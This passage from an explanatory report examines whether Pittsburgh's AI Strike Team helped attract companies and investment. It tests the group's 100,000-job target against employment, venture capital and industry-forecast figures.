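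There is even less evidence that the AI Strike Team helped attract Eos Energy Enterprises, an energy storage company. At the end of 2025, WPXI reported that Eos had recently decided to move its headquarters to Pittsburgh and that its chief executive, Joe Mastrangelo, was joining the group's board. WPXI did not say that the group had persuaded Eos to come. Mastrangelo had spoken at the group's summit that September, so he and the group were in contact. He could have joined the board because the group had helped Eos, or simply because Eos was moving to Pittsburgh.

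A more recent arrival, the defense software company Air, opened an office in Pittsburgh's Strip District in October 2026. It employs about 100 engineers in the city and expects to double that number, according to *Air opens Strip District office* (Crow, 2026). Doven wanted companies like Air, since defense was one of her chosen specialties. But Crow linked the expected hiring to a surge in military contracts, which a regional promoter has little power to award.

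### The target of 100,000 jobs

The AI Strike Team's jobs target changed as reporters repeated it. Earlier reports gave it as 100,000 "tech jobs", but by July 2026 *Invest*, a preview of a business review of the region, gave it as 100,000 "AI-related jobs" by 2028 (Marquez, 2026).

Searches found no definition of either kind of job. An "AI-related" job might mean a machine learning engineer, an electrician wiring a data center or a machinist making parts for one. The group's early publicity was broad enough to include all three. The Butler Eagle listed construction, manufacturing and highly paid technical work among the benefits that officials expected.

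If the target meant jobs that require AI skills, it was out of reach from the start. Axios (2025) reported 281 such openings in Pittsburgh in January 2025, which put the region 18th in the country, ahead of Detroit, Cleveland and Columbus. Those openings were 1.6% of the total for the 75 largest metropolitan areas, so all 75 together had about 17,600. The AI Strike Team's target was almost six times that number. One month's advertisements do not capture all hiring, but filling 281 new AI jobs every month from January 2025 to December 2028 would still have added only about 13,500.

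A broader definition would include everyone in computer and mathematical work. The metropolitan area had 32,200 such workers in 2024, according to the Allegheny Institute's *Pittsburgh-area computer and information jobs 1990 to 2024*. The institute campaigns for limited government, but it took the figure from an official survey. The total was 10,880 higher than in 2000 but had been flat for the last ten years of that period. Another 100,000 workers would have more than quadrupled the total.

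The target of 100,000 new jobs equalled about 8.5% of the metropolitan area's nonfarm employment, which was about 1.18 million in February 2026. Unemployment was 3.5% in April, which suggests that roughly 40,000 people were looking for work. Most of the new jobs would have had to go to people who moved to the region, commuted from outside it or left other local employers. Doven told Babcock that the region already had two vacancies for every person who wanted a job, which would mean it was shorter of workers than of jobs.

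Searches found no official count of the area's computer workers after 2024, so progress cannot yet be measured directly. Total employment figures are too broad to help, because a new hospital job counts the same as one at a robotics company.

Data centers could contribute little to the target. Amazon's $20 billion investment in Pennsylvania comes to $8.3 million for each permanent job the state expected. At that rate, 100,000 permanent jobs would require about $833 billion, considerably more than Stargate planned to spend in the whole country.

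The jobs target also covered work outside data centers, and other employers need far less capital. Hellbender's plan came to about $40,000 per promised job, roughly 0.5% of Amazon's figure. The comparison is crude because Amazon has to buy expensive equipment, while Hellbender was mainly fitting out a building. It still suggests that a region that wants jobs should look for more companies like Hellbender, though reaching the target would take about a thousand of them.

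An industry forecast points the same way. Mangum Economics, a consultancy, studied the whole state for two technology trade groups, and the Pittsburgh Technology Council's *New Study Says Manufacturing Excellence to Drive Widespread Job Creation* gives its projections for 2036:

| Type of work | Jobs in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|
| Running data centers | Nearly 8,300 |
| Building data centers | More than 8,500 a year |
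| Supplying data centers in nearby states | About 6,500 |
| Jobs supported elsewhere in the economy | 19,400 |

These add up to fewer than 43,000 jobs, and some may be counted in more than one row. The trade groups that paid for the study want to attract data centers and had no reason to prefer a low estimate. Yet the study's forecast for the entire state, for a date eight years after the AI Strike Team's deadline, is less than half the number of jobs the team wanted for the Pittsburgh region alone.

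### The commissioned study

The economic analysis that the AI Strike Team commissioned does not appear to be public. WPXI mentioned it at the end of 2025, but searches found no author, method or results.

The AI Strike Team's analysis is easy to confuse with two separate studies, the Mangum forecast and Team Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania AI & Robotics Value Chain Analysis*. For the Team Pennsylvania study, BEAM Collaborative and U3 Advisors mapped the state's AI and robotics companies and their suppliers.

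The missing study might explain where the 100,000 figure came from and which jobs it covered. It could also show that the group chose the number first and looked for support later. Either way, the figure would be an estimate of the opportunity and could not show what the region had gained.

### Record investment in fewer companies

Press reports give two investment figures for 2024, $999 million and $1.89 billion, and both are correct. The smaller figure covers only venture capital from professional funds, which buy stakes in young companies. The larger one also includes investment from corporations and other sources. Both come from an annual report by the accounting firm EY and Innovation Works, a local startup investor (*Life Sciences, AI Companies Drive Record VC Investment in Pittsburgh Tech Ecosystem*).

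The table combines that release with EY's figures for 2025. The "other" row is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | $999 million | $2.06 billion |
| Corporate investment | $377.5 million | $185.2 million |
| Other | About $510 million | About $45 million |
| Total | $1.89 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Companies that raised money | 182 | About 124 |

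Venture capital more than doubled to a record in 2025, the AI Strike Team's first year, while total technology investment rose by only 21%. That total was still below the $3.12 billion that Pennsylvania Business Report's *Pittsburgh’s tech sector sees massive venture capital investment deals during 2024* reported for 2023.

Skild AI and the medical software company Abridge account for much of the money. In 2024 Skild raised $300 million and Abridge $400 million, while all other companies together raised about $300 million. In 2025 Abridge raised another $550 million in two rounds, according to WPXI. Skild did not announce a round that year, but the investment database PitchBook recorded one of about $500 million. Without those two companies, the 2025 total falls to around $1 billion.

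On this rough calculation, venture capital for the rest of the region more than tripled in a year, so growth extended beyond the two giant startups in the headlines. However, the calculation mixes sources, and EY may have used a different figure for Skild. One of Abridge's rounds may also belong in the 2024 total, which would make the 2025 remainder larger. The gains were narrow, since the number of companies raising money fell by almost a third.

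The pattern continued in the first quarter of 2026, when Skild's $1.4 billion round made up more than 80% of the region's venture capital, according to the news site Technical.ly. The other companies raised about $300 million, more than twice the region's usual quarterly total of $124 million.

The AI Strike Team had set out to bring venture funds to Pittsburgh, so this is the kind of result it wanted. But in its account of the team's work at the end of 2025, WPXI named no fund that the team had attracted. Skild and Abridge were both raising hundreds of millions of dollars before the group existed. Abridge's chief executive joined the group's board six months after the company's second funding round of 2025.

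Venture investment also rebounded nationally in 2025 and was increasingly concentrated in AI, according to Darrell Smalley of EY in a release from Innovation Works. A city with a leading AI university and two fast-growing AI companies should do well in such a year. The amount invested doesn't determine how many local jobs it will support, because a Pittsburgh company can spend the money on staff or computing elsewhere.

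### Who deserves the credit?

A researcher would have to estimate what would have happened without the AI Strike Team to work out what it achieved. Researchers usually do this by comparing the region with similar ones that had no such campaign, in this case looking at changes after January 2025. If venture capital doubled both in Pittsburgh and in those regions, the campaign probably added little, but it might explain some of the difference if venture capital rose by only half elsewhere.

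Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to do well. Most large cities have their own promoters, so a region with no campaign may not exist. Pittsburgh's figures also depend heavily on one or two companies, so a delay of a few months in a single Skild funding round could change whether the AI Strike Team looks like a success or a failure.

Several other recruiters were pursuing the same companies and investors. In September 2025 the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania said that Governor Shapiro's administration had secured over $25.6 billion in private investment and more than 12,400 new jobs since he took office. Amazon accounted for $20 billion of the investment. The state also had $500 million to prepare business sites, while the AI Strike Team could only recommend sites. Even so, the state's total for all of Pennsylvania was about an eighth of the group's target.

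Senator McCormick was also promoting the state, telling Axios at his July 2025 summit that "a big part of the opportunity is to sell our story." Doven had described her task in much the same way.

Carnegie Mellon has a longer-standing claim to credit for attracting companies. According to the university, its president, Farnam Jahanian, said that over 100 firms had chosen to locate in the region to work on robotics and AI. He has an interest in emphasizing the university's appeal, but many of the region's best-known AI companies come from its laboratories or graduates. Allison Seo, a graduate student there, told Pittsburgh Magazine that many people stay because of local employers such as Google and IBM. Both companies had offices in Pittsburgh before the AI Strike Team existed.

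With so many promoters, several can easily list the same investment. Marquez described Amazon's $20 billion as a pledge to "the region", although the state had announced it as an investment in Pennsylvania as a whole. Adding up the promoters' lists would therefore exaggerate what Pittsburgh received.

The AI Strike Team could still have mattered in ways that leave few public traces, such as an introduction that saved a company several months. The best way to find out would be to ask Waymo, Hellbender and Eos when they made their decisions, whom they had talked to by then and what they would otherwise have done.

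### Will AI companies bring many jobs?

Some doubters accept that AI companies will come but expect them to employ few people. Data centers are the usual example. Amazon's project was supposed to create about four temporary construction jobs for every permanent one.

Supporters reasonably argue that a long series of data centers could give construction workers steady work even though each job ends, since they normally move from one project to the next. The Mangum forecast is for more than 8,500 construction jobs every year through 2036. Researchers at the property firm CBRE also say that data centers can lead to long-term investment nearby, Axios reported. But neither benefit would help a host town much if the builders live elsewhere and leave when they finish.

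Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon thinks robotics progresses slowly, while Doven told the Pennsylvania Press Club that physical AI was about to have a "hockey stick moment" and would grow almost tenfold in value by 2030, according to The Keystone. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, offers some support for her optimism, since Babcock reported that it was the first to launch a commercial driverless trucking service on public roads. But Carnegie Mellon's first self-driving cars date from the 1980s, so reaching that point took about four decades. Even if physical AI becomes a large local industry, it may not do so by a 2028 deadline.

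Mark Muro of Brookings made a stronger case for the specialty, telling Babcock that the American AI boom gives too little attention to manufacturing and other practical uses, which are Pittsburgh's strengths. He also noted that Silicon Valley had at least 60 startups worth more than $1 billion. Marquez counted eight in the Pittsburgh region over the past decade.

AI may also eliminate some of the region's existing jobs. Doven told Babcock that "software jobs are in peril", although she saw strong demand for highly specialized AI workers. The risk is considerable for Pittsburgh because growth in fields such as software development offset the loss of other computer jobs there between 2014 and 2024, according to the Allegheny Institute. The region could make progress toward a target that counts only new jobs even if it lost as many programmers as it gained AI specialists.

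Doven replied that AI can fill jobs nobody wants. She pointed to a Bakery Square restaurant that was paying dishwashers well above the market rate because it could not find enough of them. A robot could help that restaurant, but it would add to the region's tech employment only if a local company built or maintained it.

The Allegheny Institute expects AI to add few jobs directly but thinks it could have a large effect on the industries that use it. If so, Pittsburgh might benefit mainly through more productive hospitals, factories and banks, and counting AI companies would miss most of that benefit.

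Doven has also argued that doing nothing would be worse. "If we don't lean in, we are going to die," she told Pittsburgh Magazine, describing AI as necessary just to keep the region's economic position. By that standard, the campaign could succeed without a net gain in jobs, if it prevented losses. Testing the claim would require a forecast of how many jobs the region would lose without AI, which the unpublished study is the most likely source to contain.
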